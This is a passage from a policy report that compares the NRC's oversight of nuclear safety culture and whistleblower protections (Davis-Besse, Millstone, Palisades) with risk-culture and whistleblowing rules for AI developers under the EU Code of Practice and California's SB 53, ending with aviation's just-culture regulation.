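- In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006), and a grand jury indicted three former employees.

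None of these penalties was for a poor safety culture, but safety culture did affect when FirstEnergy could restart the plant. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*, the company committed to keeping the reactor shut until it had replaced the head and made changes to the safety culture. The NRC judged the plant ready in 2004 and continued extra inspections until 2009, reviewing 20 independent assessments during that time.

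At the $40 a megawatt-hour assumed earlier in this report, a one-gigawatt reactor that sells no power for two years loses about $700 million in sales. Davis-Besse is slightly smaller and prices may have been lower, but even half that figure is about ten times the two fines combined. FirstEnergy would have lost some of that money during the repair anyway. Still, a company facing such losses has a strong reason to take the regulator's view of its safety culture seriously, whether or not the law requires that culture to be good.

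### How inspectors record culture

The NRC already had a system that could have detected the warning signs. Since 2000 it has supervised power plants through the Reactor Oversight Process, in which inspectors grade each finding by colour. Green means very low safety significance, white low to moderate, yellow substantial and red high. The NRC uses these grades and data that the plants report, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, to place each plant in a column of a table called the Action Matrix. Plants in the first column get only the standard "baseline" inspections, and plants in later columns get more.

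After Davis-Besse, the NRC changed its oversight process to detect a weakening safety culture sooner. Inspectors began to tag findings with a "cross-cutting aspect", meaning an underlying cause that could affect many parts of a plant. For example, if mechanics put a pump back together wrongly, the finding is the faulty pump. The inspector then chooses from a list of 23 aspects the one that best explains the mistake, such as poor instructions or too few staff. Fourteen of the aspects concern human performance, six concern finding and fixing problems, and three concern whether staff feel able to speak up.

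According to the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025), six findings tagged with the same aspect within twelve months make a "cross-cutting theme", as does a large enough number of findings in one of the three broad areas. If the theme lasts for three assessment periods in a row, the NRC can declare a "cross-cutting issue", a formal criticism of the plant that carries no fine.

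The NRC has rarely gone that far. Between 2015, when it raised the threshold for a theme from four findings to six, and 2025, plants reached a theme 18 times and the agency declared two issues. Under the old threshold, plants would have reached 89 themes. The staff concluded that companies correct themselves before the NRC needs to step in, and noted that half of those 89 themes would have lasted only one assessment period. But some inspectors thought the thresholds were too high.

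Some evidence suggests that the tags measure something real. An NRC review found that plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to drop out of the best column within a year, and nearly twice as likely to have an event that could have led to a serious accident. This partly answers the objection that safety culture is only a label given to accidents after they happen. But a theme is assigned by counting findings, so a plant with many findings is more likely to have one, whatever its culture. The review may therefore mainly show that plants with problems tend to keep having them.

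### What has changed since 2025

The Trump administration has ordered the NRC to inspect less. Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, told the agency to revise the Reactor Oversight Process "to reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in 2024, had already required the NRC to look for more efficient ways to inspect.

The commissioners made the first set of decisions in January 2026, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). Inspectors will tag each finding with one of the three broad areas instead of choosing among the 23 aspects. The staff had argued that choosing a single aspect was subjective and took too much time, and that themes had appeared twice as often at the level of the broad areas. Some in the industry had wanted to abolish the tags because companies already monitor their own culture. The staff objected that the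 programme was the only part of the oversight process that tracked safety culture.

Another January decision may matter more. Three white findings used to move a plant into the third column, where NRC inspectors determine for themselves whether safety culture contributed to its problems. White findings no longer add up to such a move. The staff admitted that the independent check on culture would be lost in these cases, and suggested the NRC could use a separate inspection of whether employees feel free to speak up. No plant had reached the third column through white findings since 2015, so the immediate effect is small.

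In March 2026 the commissioners approved the cut in inspections that was still a proposal when Nilsen reported on it. The NRC staff's plan in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) was to reduce annual baseline inspection at a typical site by 38%, from 2,018 hours to 1,245, while keeping the resident inspectors. The 38% includes changes made in 2025 and a separate proposal to cut security inspections.

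The case for the cut is that plants have become safer while inspection hours have stayed about the same. Events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60% in 25 years. Unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have occurred at about half the rate of the early 2000s, despite a slight recent rise. The average number of findings worse than green per year has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before, though the staff attribute part of this to a change in how they grade security findings. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, 90 of the 95 reactors were in the highest performance category for 2025. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in an NRC press release (2026) that the changes "right-size our oversight program".

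The unplanned shutdowns are the strongest part of this evidence, because they happen whether or not an inspector is there. The number of findings is weaker evidence, because it also falls when inspectors look less. None of this evidence shows how much of the improvement came from the inspections.

Commissioner Bradley Crowell voted for most of the package but raised several objections in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*. He called the staff's history of inspection hours somewhat misleading because it left out a peak of nearly 2,400 hours between 2007 and 2012. Measured from that peak, the cut is 48%. He cited Davis-Besse as proof that individual companies can go wrong even in a mature industry. He also recalled that, before the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing new plants to watch the existing ones. In the same March decision, the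 commissioners referred to the agency's focus shifting "from oversight to licensing".

The NRC staff had proposed ending the inspection that checks whether a company finds and corrects its own problems. Crowell wanted to keep it, and the commissioners did, but they made it smaller and narrower and moved it from every two years to every three. Crowell also wrote that engineering inspections should stay annual until the NRC had properly reviewed the new programme. In March, the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) moved these to every three years too.

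His colleague Matthew Marzano, in *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*, had supported the simpler tags in the January decision. He added that big changes to the process were acceptable only if the NRC could still detect a decline in performance.

A less visible change affects the evidence used to judge safety culture. Inspectors used to write up a problem as a finding if it could have led to something worse. Under the new screening, a problem generally has to have had an actual impact, such as putting safety equipment out of action. Companies must still correct the other problems, but these will no longer appear as findings in public reports. The staff acknowledged that fewer green findings might affect the cross-cutting issues programme. The commissioners asked for a review of the threshold for a theme, and if it stays the same, plants will reach it even less often.

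In 2000 the NRC and the industry did not regard acid deposits on a reactor head as a significant safety concern, and an inspector using the new criteria might well have called them minor. The staff also proposed to spend fewer hours checking for boric acid corrosion because the industry had performed well in that area.

The policy statement remains in place. The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* page, last reviewed in December 2025, still sets out the expectation and all nine traits, and neither of the 2026 decisions mentions withdrawing the statement. The NRC is phasing out the aspects, although its July 2026 index still listed the 2019 manual chapter on them. The expectation has therefore not changed since 2011, but the NRC now collects less evidence of whether companies meet it.

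### The European version for AI

The nearest equivalent for AI developers is Measure 8.3 of the EU's Code of Practice, which commits signatories to promoting a "healthy risk culture". The measure is in the safety and security chapter, which covers "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Signatories promise to ensure that the people responsible for these risks take a reasoned and balanced approach to them. The measure lists seven example indicators of a healthy risk culture, which the table compares with the NRC's traits.

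| Indicator in Measure 8.3 | Closest NRC trait | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | Leadership safety values and actions | What leaders did when a safety problem threatened a launch date |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | Questioning attitude | Written objections and the replies to them |
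| Incentives and independence let risk staff judge without bias and discourage excessive risk-taking | No direct match | Bonus terms and reporting lines |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework | Environment for raising concerns | The questions, response rate and results |
| Staff use internal reporting channels and the company acts on the reports | Problem identification and resolution | The number of reports and how long each took to resolve |
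| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | Environment for raising concerns | The policy and the annual notice |
| The company does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe | Environment for raising concerns | Dismissals, demotions and legal threats after a disclosure |

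The European list is narrower. Three of its seven indicators are about speaking up, and none is about planning everyday work safely or learning from other companies' accidents, even though failure to learn from such accidents was one of the main failures at Davis-Besse. The list is also easier to check, because an outsider can read a bonus scheme but would struggle to verify that trust and respect exist throughout an organisation. The NRC noted in 2011 that some financial incentives could work against a safe decision, but it did not include incentives among its traits.

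The signatories of this chapter include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused to sign the Code, and no Chinese developer was on the list of signatories that the European Commission published in August 2025.

The Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for these models through its AI Office. The rules took effect in August 2025. For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone, and it promised to work with signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

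Those fines are for breaking the Act, which does not mention risk culture. The Code is voluntary and its indicators are only examples, so a company that never surveyed its staff would not automatically be in breach. The AI Office is therefore in much the same position as the NRC was with Davis-Besse. It would have to find a concrete failure, such as a missing risk assessment or an unreported incident, and could then examine the company culture that allowed it.

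The companies' published frameworks cover part of the list. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has an internal Safety Advisory Group review the risks of new models and make recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject. Employees can report suspected breaches under a separate policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as of May 2025, let staff report breaches anonymously to a named officer and committed the company not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. Neither document dealt with bonuses or gave the results of a staff survey. Both described channels for speaking up, but not whether anyone used them or what happened after a report.

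### What an expectation needs behind it

The NRC's expectation had force at Davis-Besse because binding rules backed it. Those rules required FirstEnergy to control corrosion, correct known problems, and give the NRC complete and accurate information. Without the last requirement, FirstEnergy could have deceived the NRC about the reactor head at little legal risk, and the NRC would have had to judge its culture from whatever the company chose to disclose.

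FirstEnergy also needed the NRC's permission to run the plant, so the NRC could treat a change in culture as part of being ready to restart. The AI Office has a version of this power, since it can restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. American regulators have no comparable legal power tied to how an AI developer treats safety internally, so the same expectation from them would be only advice.

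The AI Office mostly lacks a steady supply of small findings. NRC inspectors recorded 972 findings in ten years under just one procedure, which covers how plants identify and fix their problems. With that many findings, an agency can see the same cause recurring at one plant while the consequences are still minor. The AI Office has no inspectors inside the companies and relies largely on their own documents and their reports of serious incidents. The Code already asks companies to include a root cause analysis in those reports, and the AI Office could tag each cause as NRC inspectors do. But if a company reports only two or three serious incidents a year, it would take two years or more to collect the six findings that the NRC has treated as a theme.

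## Raising concerns without fear: the safety-conscious work environment

The freedom to raise concerns has more legal backing than any other trait on the NRC's list of nine. A company that fires a mechanic for reporting a faulty valve breaks federal law. But the plant is just as unsafe if its mechanics have learned to keep quiet about valves, even though the company may have broken no law. The NRC treats these as separate problems. It enforces a ban on retaliation, and it also expects every plant to maintain a safety-conscious work environment, in which people feel free to speak.

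### The ban on retaliation

Congress banned retaliation in the nuclear industry in 1978, in what is now section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. The ban protects employees of both licensees and their contractors. Employers may not punish workers for reporting a suspected breach of nuclear safety law, for refusing to take part in one after explaining why, or for giving evidence about one. Punishment includes dismissal, demotion, threats and blacklisting.

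Companies that retaliate seldom admit it. They point to a reorganisation or to the worker's poor record, so a case often depends on who has to prove what. Congress changed the burden of proof in 1992. The worker must show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment, which is easier than showing that it was the main reason. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action without the report. This is a higher standard than in most civil cases, where a claim need only be more likely true than not.

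Suppose a plant dismisses a welder two weeks after she reports bad welds, and the company says it did so because she was late three times. The timing may be enough to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. To win, the company would need evidence such as attendance records showing that it also dismissed workers who were late three times and had reported nothing.

The welder has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate her, repay her lost wages and compensate her. If the department has not reached a final decision within a year, she can take the case to federal court.

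The NRC has its own version of the ban, 10 CFR 50.7. The agency can enforce it by fining the company or acting against its licence, but it cannot get a worker's job back. The regulation also bars companies from using employment terms or legal settlements to discourage workers from taking information to the NRC.

Neither ban protects a worker from discipline for unrelated reasons. Section 211 also excludes anyone who deliberately breaks the rules without the employer's direction, and it gives little protection to a worker who wants to report their own honest mistake. Aviation has tried harder to protect such workers.

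### What the NRC expects beyond the law

In 1996 the NRC issued a policy statement on the freedom to raise safety concerns. The NRC's *Safety Culture/Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Followup* (2021) describes a safety-conscious work environment as one in which managers encourage employees to raise concerns, and employees can take them to management or the NRC without fear of retaliation. In such an environment, the company also reviews each concern promptly, gives it the right priority, resolves it, and tells the person who raised it what happened.

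Workers often keep quiet about safety concerns for reasons other than fear. A worker who reports three problems and never hears back will probably not report a fourth, even if nobody has threatened them. The NRC defines a chilled work environment as one in which employees perceive that the company is suppressing or discouraging safety concerns. A single event, such as a supervisor losing his temper in a meeting, can cause one.

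The Palisades nuclear plant shows why the NRC distinguishes retaliation from chill. In 2014, when Entergy owned the plant, 29 security officers told the NRC that they were not comfortable raising safety concerns because they feared retaliation from their supervisors (Michigan Public, *Nuclear regulators flag concerns over safety culture among security officers at Palisades*, 2014). Their fear was not a violation, so the NRC took no enforcement action. Chris Mikusko, who had worked in security there for 28 years, told Michigan Public (2014) that all four security teams had complained to the plant's top manager and "nothing was ever done".

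Another officer claimed that her supervisors had retaliated against her for raising concerns. The NRC investigated and found no discrimination, according to Smith (2015), but continued its inquiry into the chilled environment among the officers. The agency could reject her claim without concluding that the other officers felt free to raise concerns.

### What happens to a concern

Most concerns stay within the plant. A worker tells a supervisor or writes a condition report, which goes into the company's corrective action programme, the system for recording problems and tracking repairs. Workers who do not trust their supervisor can use the employee concerns programme, an office outside the normal chain of command that investigates complaints and protects complainants' identities. Companies run these programmes and decide how independent they are.

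Workers can also go straight to the NRC by speaking to any of its employees, including the resident inspector, or by calling a hotline. The agency prefers that they try their employer first, because the employer can usually fix the problem faster, according to ISHN's *Defining a safety conscious work environment*.

The NRC calls a claim of this kind an allegation, meaning an unproven assertion that something is wrong in work it regulates. An Allegation Review Board of NRC managers and specialists decides how to handle it. The board can send an inspector, ask the company for an explanation, or pass the case to the agency's investigators if it suggests deliberate wrongdoing. The NRC writes to the person who made the allegation when it receives it and again when it closes the case. If the allegation is about retaliation, the agency usually offers mediation before it investigates.

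Asking the company is quick, but it may reveal who complained. If only two people work on a pump, the company can infer from an NRC letter about that pump that one of them probably complained.

In 2005 the NRC published guidance on how managers can prevent a chilled environment. It suggests that companies:

- train supervisors to respond well when someone brings them a problem,
- give staff a way to report that avoids their own supervisor,
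- use surveys and interviews to find out whether people are willing to speak,
- hold contractors to the same expectations, and
- have senior managers check proposed dismissals and other penalties for signs of retaliation.

The guidance also covers cases where a company dismisses someone for a good reason shortly after that person raised a concern. Colleagues who do not know the reason may think the dismissal was retaliation. The NRC therefore wants managers to consider how a penalty will look to others and to address that impression, even when the penalty is fair. The guidance is advisory, so a company that ignores it breaks no rule.

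The NRC also checks for problems without waiting for a complaint. Its *Problem Identification and Resolution* (2026), the procedure for the inspection that the commissioners scaled back in March, requires inspectors to confirm that a company has established a safety-conscious work environment. The team visit usually involves two inspectors and takes 64 to 81 hours, most of it spent on other things. If part of a company reports very few problems, inspectors should consider that its staff may be setting too high a threshold for reporting.

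When inspectors find signs of a chilled environment, the NRC can order a more detailed inspection under its procedure 93100. Inspectors read the past 18 months of allegations and employee concerns files. They look for fear and for conditions that can produce it, such as heavy overtime, schedule pressure, long backlogs and supervisors who ignore problems.

The inspectors then talk to staff in groups of 8 to 12 people from the same work group, for about an hour. They choose the participants at random from the organisation chart, so the company cannot select its most satisfied employees. They aim to hear from 10 to 20% of each work group, and they talk to supervisors separately. Their questions include whether anyone has received a negative response after writing a condition report, and whether any recent event could have discouraged people from raising a concern. The published findings do not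 identify the participants.

### Millstone

The NRC's hardest case was Millstone, a Connecticut site where Northeast Utilities ran three reactors. In 1993 the agency proposed a $100,000 fine because managers had harassed Paul Blanch, an engineer who had raised concerns about faulty instruments. Another engineer, George Galatis, objected that Unit 1 was moving its whole core of used fuel into a storage pool at each refuelling, sooner after shutdown than its safety documents allowed. Galatis got little response from his managers and eventually went to the NRC, whose staff already knew about the practice. *Time* put his story on its cover in March 1996.

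By the end of that month all three reactors were out of service. An NRC review group examined how the company had handled employees' concerns over the previous decade and found a workplace that did not tolerate dissent. It also criticised the NRC's handling of the complaints.

On 24 October 1996 the NRC ordered Northeast Utilities to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation. The order also required an independent third party, approved by the NRC, to oversee the plan. The company hired Little Harbor Consultants. The firm's staff interviewed workers, watched how managers handled cases, and reported in public meetings. A separate order required outside engineers to check that the reactors matched their design documents.

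The reactors could not restart until the NRC's commissioners voted to allow it. On the work environment, the company had to show that employees were willing to raise concerns, that managers resolved them, that the employee concerns programme worked, and that managers could recognise and deal with retaliation.

John Carroll and Sachi Hatakenaka described the recovery in *MIT Sloan Management Review* in 2001. In August 1997, with Little Harbor's oversight already in place, the company dismissed two contractors who had raised concerns. After an internal investigation, management accepted that the dismissals were wrong and set up a board of executives to review serious disciplinary action before it took effect. The oversight had not prevented the mistake, but it would have made the mistake very hard for managers to hide.

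Unit 3 restarted in July 1998 and Unit 2 in May 1999. Northeast Utilities decided to retire Unit 1. In 1997 the NRC proposed a $2.1 million fine, then a record. In 1999 the company pleaded guilty to federal crimes, including false statements to the NRC, and paid $10 million. Keeping three reactors shut for more than two years cost far more than the two penalties combined. The company also changed its leaders and spent heavily on repairs during the shutdown, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from outside oversight.

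### Palisades in 2026

Palisades shut down in 2022. Holtec, which makes storage casks for nuclear waste and had never run a reactor, bought the plant to dismantle it but then decided to restart it. Nobody in the United States has yet restarted a plant after it entered decommissioning. According to The Nation's *Is America Headed Toward A New “Nuclear Golden Age”?*, the project has a $1.5 billion federal loan guarantee and $300 million from the state of Michigan, and the federal government has awarded another $1.3 billion to two cooperatives that will buy the electricity. Holtec has missed its own restart dates, so its managers are probably under production pressure.

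Inspectors had already found problems with reporting at Palisades. In February 2026, sensors detected raised levels of airborne radiation in a work area. Michigan Public's *Federal inspectors say Palisades failed to follow regulations on radiation exposure* (2026) describes the two violations the NRC found afterwards. Workers had failed to tell the radiation protection manager, or to write condition reports when conditions called for them to stop work. This may have been carelessness, but an inspector who sees missing reports has to ask why nobody wrote them.

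On 20 July the NRC began an inspection under procedure 93100, after its routine inspections and "other avenues" had raised concerns about the work environment. The three-person team, which included the manager of the NRC's safety culture programme, finished on 3 September. The agency published the results on 13 October in its *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report* (2026).

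The inspectors found no violations or significant safety problems, and judged that most staff felt free to raise safety concerns. But in two departments, supply chain and quality assurance, they found that some people hesitated to use all the available channels because they feared retaliation. Managers had had chances to notice the problem from information in the corrective action programme, the employee concerns programme and elsewhere, and their efforts to address it had not worked.

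The supply chain department buys the plant's parts, and quality assurance checks that parts and work meet the required standard. NRC rules require quality assurance staff to have enough independence from cost and schedule to identify problems. Palisades apparently met that requirement formally while people in quality assurance were afraid to speak up. The NRC wrote that independent verification of work and supervisory oversight would keep the plant safe in the meantime, and that it remained confident about the restart. I find this less reassuring because the people who were afraid included some whose job is to check everyone else's work.

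The NRC (2026) announced the document as a "chilling effect letter". In it, the agency asked Holtec to tell the workforce about the letter and to have an independent organisation with experience of such assessments evaluate the site. It wanted a plan within 30 days, explaining among other things:

- what Holtec would do straight away,
- how it would keep the evaluators independent,
- how it would check whether other departments had the same problem, and
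- how it would measure whether its corrections worked.

The NRC would then meet Holtec to discuss the plan. These were all requests. The NRC issues an order when it wants to bind a company, as it did with Northeast Utilities, but a company that needs the regulator's cooperation to restart a reactor is unlikely to refuse a request. The letter is also public, so employees in the two departments could read that the NRC had believed them, and reporters could ask Holtec about it.

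Holtec submitted its plan within its one-month deadline. Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns* reports that the company had already held town hall meetings, put up posters and sent staff messages from senior managers. Its assessment team would interview workers in December, report in January 2027 and follow up in February. The plan states that site personnel "will not control interview selection", sit in on confidential interviews or change the findings. These terms address the main ways a company could compromise the assessment, and the follow-up may show whether anything has changed. However, Holtec set up the team itself, whereas at Millstone the NRC had to approve the overseer.

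The timing is harder to defend. In October the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said he expected the reactor to restart by the end of 2026, according to UA.News' *US energy secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*. On that schedule the plant would run before the assessors had reported. A source close to Holtec told The National that the company hoped for March 2027. The NRC made culture part of the restart decision at Davis-Besse and Millstone but has not done so at Palisades, on the grounds that the trouble is confined to two departments. That is a real difference from Millstone, where the NRC had found harassment and a site-wide problem.

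Opponents of the restart are not satisfied. In April, Arnie Gundersen, a nuclear engineer who advises the campaign group Don't Waste Michigan, accused the agency of inconsistency. His white paper, *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Double Standard* (Gundersen, 2026), compares its inspection requirements at Millstone 1, Turkey Point in Florida and Palisades. After the October letter, he told The National that more than half the people in the two departments believed managers would fire them for raising concerns, a figure that does not appear in the letter. He also pointed out that a fuel assembly had tipped over on 30 August, during the inspection, and that nine of fifteen reactor operators had failed their licensing exam. The NRC said the fuel incident released no radiation, and workers later retrieved the assembly.

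An earlier case shows what can go wrong in a chilled department. In March 2016 the NRC wrote to the Tennessee Valley Authority about the Watts Bar plant, where control room operators did not feel free to challenge managers who wanted to keep to the schedule. The letter came four months after a startup in which operators had gone along with a step that some of them doubted, and the water level in part of the reactor's cooling system had risen out of control. If the NRC had written sooner, it might have prevented this. In 2020 the NRC proposed a fine of about $900,000 over the startup and the inaccurate information the agency received about it.

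### Dissent inside the NRC

The NRC also has procedures for its own staff to disagree with a decision, called the Differing Views Program. An employee can refuse to concur with a document or file a formal opinion for others to review. The agency overhauled the programme in 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) lists the overhaul among recent changes under Executive Order 14300 but does not describe what changed. The overhaul could have made dissent easier or harder, which matters more now than it would have a few years ago because the same reforms are cutting inspections, and NRC employees are among the few people in a position to say that a cut has gone too far.

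Little evidence is available on how the NRC treats its own dissenters. The law requires the agency to count supervisors who violate its whistleblower protection standards, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, told Congress in June that it had no confirmed violations in the 2025 fiscal year (Nieh, 2026). This is good news if staff feel free to complain. But the NRC's own inspectors learn to be suspicious of a department that reports very little, and Lochbaum's focus group had described an office where staff thought it unwise to object.

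### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, the shares in the company's profits that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, refused to sign and believed that he was giving up most of his family's wealth.

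Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision allowing it. OpenAI released most former employees from the agreement and dropped the threat. But the terms could silence people even if OpenAI never enforced them, because few people would risk their equity to find out whether it would.

The nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.7, would have prohibited only some of the restrictions in OpenAI's agreements with its staff. It bars reactor owners from using employment terms to discourage staff from going to the NRC, but it does not give workers a general right to criticise their employer in the press. Nuclear workers have less need of that right because they can take their concerns to a regulator. Former OpenAI employees had no equivalent body to tell if they worried that the company was moving too fast. The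 nearest was the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to it that OpenAI's agreements illegally restricted contact with regulators.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies for four commitments:

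- no agreements that forbid criticism over risk,
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body,
- a culture in which staff can criticise openly while protecting trade secrets, and
- no retaliation against people who share confidential information publicly after other channels have failed.

Companies were bound to find the last request the hardest to accept. It would let employees judge when the internal process had failed, and a mistaken or malicious employee could publish something that helps competitors or attackers. The signatories anticipated this objection, saying they would not need to go public if an adequate confidential channel existed. Nuclear workers have roughly this arrangement with the NRC.

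### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is the first American law to protect employees who report catastrophic AI risks. Its retaliation rules adopt the burden of proof used in nuclear law but cover fewer people than nuclear law does.

| | Nuclear: section 211 | AI: SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of licensees and their contractors, in any job | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
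| What they can report | Suspected breaches of nuclear safety law | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
| Whom they can tell | Their employer, the NRC, Congress | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| Who must prove what | The worker shows a contributing factor, then the company needs clear and convincing evidence | The same |
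| Where they complain | Department of Labor, then federal court | State court |

A "catastrophic risk" is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must come from certain causes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates on their response to the person who made the report, and tell their directors about the reports every quarter. The monthly updates partly provide the feedback called for in the NRC's 1996 policy. From 2027 the attorney general will publish anonymized yearly summaries of the reports that reach the state.

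A data centre engineer might notice that her company has released a model without a test promised in its published safety framework. This would breach SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their frameworks. She is probably not a "covered employee" under the act, because assessing risk is not her job, but she has some protection from an older California law that covers any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government. The older law would not help her if the company had never promised the test and she simply thought the model was dangerous. SB 53 also does not protect contractors who test models, though section 211 has always covered their nuclear counterparts.

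The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, and EU whistleblower law has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In the US, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover contractors, protect reports of dangers even when no law has been broken, and stop companies from making staff sign these rights away. The bill went to committee and does not appear to have passed.

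OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024. The policy lets staff report through managers, the legal department or an anonymous hotline, and confirms that they may contact government agencies. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Since then, SB 53 and Measure 8.3 of the EU's Code of Practice have given the others more reason to write a policy and show it to staff, though neither requires them to publish it.

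### Would the NRC's approach work at AI developers?

In both industries, staff see dangers before anyone outside does, but their employer controls their pay and careers. The nuclear approach relies on several conditions, and AI developers meet some of them better than others.

Workers need a standard to measure a concern against. Galatis could point to Millstone's safety documents and say the plant was not following them. SB 53 creates a similar standard by holding large developers to their published frameworks, although the companies write these themselves and can make them vague. A researcher who believes the framework itself is too weak has no document to cite.

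They also need a law that makes retaliation expensive. California has such a law, but it covers only a limited group. Much, but not all, of the American industry is in the state.

Frontier AI oversight lacks a regulator that does what the NRC did at Palisades. NRC inspectors chose whom to interview, promised not to identify them, and told the public that staff in two departments were afraid to raise concerns, although the company had broken no rule. California's attorney general has to wait for someone to come forward. The AI Office can demand documents, but a document request would not have found the fear in Holtec's quality assurance department. People in a badly chilled department are the least likely to volunteer a report, so an authority that only receives reports will hear least from the departments where fear is worst.

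Part of this gap would be easy to close. Procedure 93100 is public, and an outside auditor at an AI developer could follow most of it, including the random selection of staff. The signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire auditors, who could start with the teams that test models before release. But an auditor reports to the company that pays for the audit, and nobody could make the company publish a finding that its evaluation team was afraid of the product team.

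Small teams would also need a different method. If inspectors interviewed 10 to 20% of a 25-person safety team, they would hear from three to five people, and a manager could probably guess who said what. That would be harder at Palisades, which has more than a thousand workers. On a small team, inspectors would do better to interview everyone.

AI companies will object that staff who talk to outsiders may reveal trade secrets. This worry is fair when the secret is how to train a model, but it can also give a company a real or convenient reason to dismiss someone. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He said the company had complained about a memo he sent to its board on weak security. OpenAI linked the dismissal to a leak of confidential information and said his concerns had not led to it. No regulator examined who was right. In the nuclear industry, the Department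 of Labor could have taken the case and made the company prove its explanation.

The NRC has a routine procedure for confidential material. In its letter to Holtec, it said that the company's reply would be public, but that Holtec could mark proprietary passages, supply a redacted copy and explain in detail why each passage should be withheld. An AI regulator could use the same procedure if its computers were secure enough to hold the unredacted version.

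Equity is a bigger difference. A nuclear worker who loses a job loses a salary, and a court can calculate back pay. An AI researcher may hold shares worth many times their salary in a private company, which may control who can sell them and when. The company can punish someone by excluding them from a sale, without dismissing or demoting them. A useful law would have to define this as retaliation, and would probably have to cover former employees, since they may hold their shares for years.

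Only a few companies train frontier models, and a researcher known for going to regulators may find that none of them will hire them. Nuclear workers face the same danger in an industry with few employers, which is why section 211 treats blacklisting as retaliation. But AI researchers are in much greater demand than reactor technicians, and many could find another job within weeks, so resigning is a realistic way for them to protest. Because each such resignation removes a critic from the company, an inspector who interviews only the remaining staff might find a contented department. It would make sense for inspectors to call people who left in the past year as well.

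## Just culture: which mistakes aviation leaves unpunished

American nuclear law protects workers who report other people's failings but does little for those who report their own. Aviation depends heavily on self-reporting. If a pilot mishears an altitude and notices ten seconds later, nobody else may ever know, and the pilot could lose their licence by admitting it.

Just culture is aviation's attempt to make it safe to admit mistakes. Employers and regulators leave honest mistakes unpunished, but still punish gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. It is hard to decide which mistakes were honest and to get prosecutors to accept that decision.

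### The European rule

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014*, which has applied since November 2015, makes just culture binding law. Article 2 protects people from punishment for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training". A trainee controller may therefore go unpunished for an honest mistake that could look like negligence in a supervisor.

Article 4 requires certain people to report events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety. They include captains, air traffic controllers, mechanics, ground handlers and the people who design and build aircraft. Near collisions, fuel problems and structural defects must be reported even if nobody was harmed. Each person has 72 hours from becoming aware of the event to report it, usually to their employer, and the employer then has 72 hours to tell the authority. If the employer finds a risk,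 it must send the authority a preliminary analysis within 30 days of the original report and, in principle, a final one within three months. Article 5 adds voluntary reporting systems for whatever the mandatory system does not cover.

Suppose a mechanic realises on Wednesday that she fitted the wrong bolts on Monday. She must report it by Saturday, and the airline then has until Tuesday to inform the authority. The airline can ground the aircraft and retrain her, but it cannot demote her for reporting the mistake.

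The regulation protects her in several ways:

- Her name stays with the few people who process reports, and the national database never records it.
- Her employer may not subject her, or anyone else her report mentions, to "any prejudice" because of it.
- The state refrains from proceedings over an inadvertent breach that it knows about only from the report.
- Nobody may use the report against her in disciplinary or administrative proceedings.
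- Her employer must write its own just culture rules after consulting staff representatives, and the state must name a body to hear complaints about breaches.

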